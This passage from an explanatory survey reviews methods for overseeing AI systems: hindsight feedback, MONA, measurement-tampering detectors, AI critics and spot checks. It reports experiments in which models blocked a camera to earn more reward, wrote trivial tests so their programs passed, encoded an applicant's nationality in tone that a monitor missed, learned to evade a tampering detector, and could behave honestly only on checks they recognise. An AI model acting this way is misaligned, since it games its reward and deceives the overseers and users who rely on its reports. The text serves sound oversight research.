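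A language model played the customer throughout training. Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Participants rated the service twice, and buyers could return the product after learning whether it met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
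| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought (first row), so a satisfaction survey taken before then would not have revealed the problem.

Hindsight helps only with consequences that the rater gets to see. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot could have wrongly told them that no product was suitable without lowering its second rating. Slow consequences are a problem too. Liang and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a rater who sees N steps ahead can misjudge the difference between two policies by at most

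γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible total is 10 points. A rater who sees 10 steps ahead can be wrong by up to 3.1 points, while one who sees 50 steps ahead can be wrong by less than 0.05. The formula assumes the rater judges the visible steps correctly. It doesn't protect against a system that has changed what the person wants, as with Bob.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains on past events, so it needs neither a simulator nor a wait for outcomes. The model makes a prediction using only information from before the event, and its reward depends on what happened. This suits forecasting, because a prediction made in training can't affect an event that is already over. It is harder to apply to advice, because the record shows only what followed from the choices people actually made.

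### Approving one step at a time

Knowing the outcome can make feedback worse if the AI system has interfered with how people measure it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans in which an early step makes a later reward easier to get. An ordinary agent chooses each step to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step and the later terms are the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later terms with an overseer's judgement A of how useful the step will be, so that the agent maximises r₁ + A. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that look useful to the overseer.

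One test of MONA uses a simulated grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If pushing in one box without blocking the camera takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 25 steps, the agent earns 1.75, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the reward for the step that blocks the camera is −0.01 plus whatever approval the overseer gives it, and does not include the later point for the second box.

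The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked that each test was correct but not that the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, so its programs scored high but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs were better.

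In the other experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality and did about as well as is possible without it.

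MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or flatter a user in one reply. It also benefits from misleading the overseer about the step under review.

MONA and hindsight feedback therefore conflict. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. They cite this as a warning about hindsight feedback, and argue that it is safer to rate predictions and use other methods against flattery. Both sets of results can be explained by what the AI system can affect. A shop chatbot can't change a television's resolution, so showing raters the resolution corrects its false claims. The loan model, however, can influence the decision used to judge it, so basing approval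 on that decision rewards the model for influencing it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses the same grid with the camera, but considers approval that a model learns rather than one the designers specify. It treats how far approval may depend on outcomes as an open question.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Developers could also let the AI system act freely and try to recognise false successes afterwards. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four sets of examples for this purpose. One set turns the vault and its diamond into short Python programs, in which a robber and a protector each run code that may change a list containing a diamond. The three measurements taken afterwards are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

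In one false success, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of equal hardness remains in its place, and altered code makes the other two measurements give the expected answers. All three measurements agree, so a residual check on them would not detect the theft. A detector can detect it only because it also receives the program's text as input.

The researchers assumed that developers have correct answers for simple programs but only the measurements for complicated ones. Their most useful idea was to learn from failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably tampered with the measurements. They trained a language model to predict the measurements, and then a small classifier on the model's internal representations to separate these inconsistent cases from trusted ones. They then applied the classifier to cases where all the measurements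 were positive.

On the vault programs, four methods clearly beat simple alternatives, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a detector trained on correct answers. The classifier for failed tampering also did best on stories about an AI that may have faked its profits, but was far from perfect. In the most realistic task, judging whether a program that passes its tests is correct, none of the new methods beat the simple ones. That task contains no strong traces of failed tampering to learn from.

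These tests did not train an AI system to avoid the detector, but Uesato and colleagues did. They subtracted points from their apple-collecting agent whenever a separate detector suspected tampering. The detector had caught every episode of tampering by an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% without a detector. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without making the detector end the episode. The AI judge that filtered Williams and colleagues' training conversations failed in a similar way, because the chatbot learned the kinds of manipulation that the judge missed.

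Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system instead of using it as part of the reward. Training then no longer directly rewards evading the detector, but developers can still select for evasion by accident. Suppose every trained version tampers and the detector misses one in ten. If the developers discard each version it catches and train another, they have a 65% chance of releasing a tampering system within ten attempts.

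### Critiques that show raters more

Raters can also get help from a second AI model, the critic, which reads an answer and lists its possible faults. The rater checks the list before giving a score. In the reading task where people had three minutes for a long passage, a critic could quote the sentence that contradicts the answer. For an agent that hides error messages, it could point to the command that suppressed them. Critiques therefore help raters who see too little, provided the critic has access to what they miss.

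The time saved depends on how often the critic is right. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and the critic flags 8 of them, along with 18 sound programs. A rater who checks only the flagged programs examines 26 instead of 100 and can find 8 of the faulty ones. That rater misses the other two, and a rater who has learned to rely on the critic may be less likely to notice such faults.

A critic similar to the system under review will probably overlook the same mistakes, so it can introduce common-cause errors too. If developers reward critiques that raters find convincing, the critic can learn to persuade in the same way as the original system. As safeguards, developers can train the critic on faults they have already confirmed and require it to give evidence that the rater can check, such as a quotation or a failing test.

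*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) cites 2024 work by McAleese and others that used human supervision to improve model-written critiques. Uesato and colleagues mention two related proposals for helping supervisors, amplification and debate. In amplification, the trained agent assists the person judging it. Debate structures the task to make that person's job easier.

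### Spot checks with known answers

Unlike the methods above, spot checks measure how accurate the ratings are. They compare ratings with answers the developers already know, which serve the same purpose as a protected sensor. A developer can slip programs with known faults into a rater's queue to measure how many the rater misses, or give the AI system tasks whose results are easy to verify.

If a system misreports its results on 5% of tasks, 60 randomly chosen checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one false report. If it misleads only 2% of users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do, about 150 checks are needed for the same chance.

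These figures assume that the system can't tell a check from ordinary work. If it recognises 80% of the checks and reports honestly on those, only 12 of the 60 are informative, and the chance of catching a false report falls from 95% to 46%. Raters can defeat spot checks in the same way by taking more care over items that look like tests.

Secret test signals in control systems also stop working if an attacker can recognise them. An attacker who could detect the random changes in heating could add the matching temperature changes to an old recording. However, the controller adds its signal to the commands continuously, so the attacker has no untested period in which to send an unaltered recording. Spot checks, by contrast, cover only some tasks, so a system that recognises them can behave well on those tasks and badly on the rest.

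Developers can reduce this problem by choosing real tasks at random after the system has finished them, then working out the correct answers. While the system is working, nothing distinguishes the tasks they will check from the rest. This takes more effort than using prepared questions, and it is possible only for tasks that have a factually correct answer.

Checks also have to continue throughout training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026), one model proposes improvements and a second predicts how well they will work, which determines the reward. To test these predictions, the researchers carried out four proposals in each of 60 cases held out of training. They counted how many of the proposals that training would have encouraged were actually worse than the average for their case.

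This share rose from 18% at step 16 to 46% at step 64 and 55% at step 128 with a fixed predictor. It stayed between 30% and 36% at the same steps when the researchers updated the predictor during training. Someone who checked only at step 16 would have thought the fixed predictor was better. The feedback in this experiment came from a model, not people, but RLHF developers who fit a reward model once and keep using it face the same risk.

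### Rater time, performance and delay

With single-step approval, if an agent takes 50 steps to finish a task, raters have to make 50 judgements instead of one, and each requires them to predict what the step will lead to. Decoupled approval can be harder still, because raters have to judge an action that nobody carried out. Uesato and colleagues trained their agents for about 100 million steps. At ten seconds per rating, one person would need more than 30 years without a break to rate that many steps. But they point out that agents trained with other approval methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

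MONA can also make a system less capable, because the agent can't learn a good plan whose steps make no sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go. Experts first thought this move by the program AlphaGo was a mistake, but later recognised it as brilliant. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to use monitoring instead of MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still detect most cheating. METR has since found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited METR's tests more often than any other public model it had examined. The loss of performance is easier to justify where the score is unreliable, and in the programming test MONA produced better programs despite this loss.

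Delay matters most for hindsight feedback. The persuasion effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded after five to ten months, so ratings collected then would be less affected by persuasion, but by then the developer might have replaced the model that gave the answers. Simulated outcomes are available immediately but are only as accurate as the simulator. As a practical compromise, the developer could collect a few delayed ratings and use them to check the immediate ones.

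Developers who can collect careful feedback on only part of their data may still be able to use the rest. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach to each training example a description of how reliable its feedback is. When the model is in use, they tell it that a reliable monitor is judging its work. They tested this with feedback that rewarded bias in one setting and agreement with the user in another, and report better behaviour in both than with direct training on the same feedback. Developers must know which feedback is unreliable for the method to work, and spot checks could help them find out. The method also trains the model to adapt its behaviour to signs of what kind of oversight it is under, so a good result under an announced monitor is weak evidence of how the model behaves when those signs suggest that nobody reliable is checking.

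The main experiments on decoupled approval, hindsight feedback, MONA and tampering detectors used models released in 2024 or earlier. Current agents can find flaws in a scorer more directly, so they may exploit weaknesses that those models did not find.
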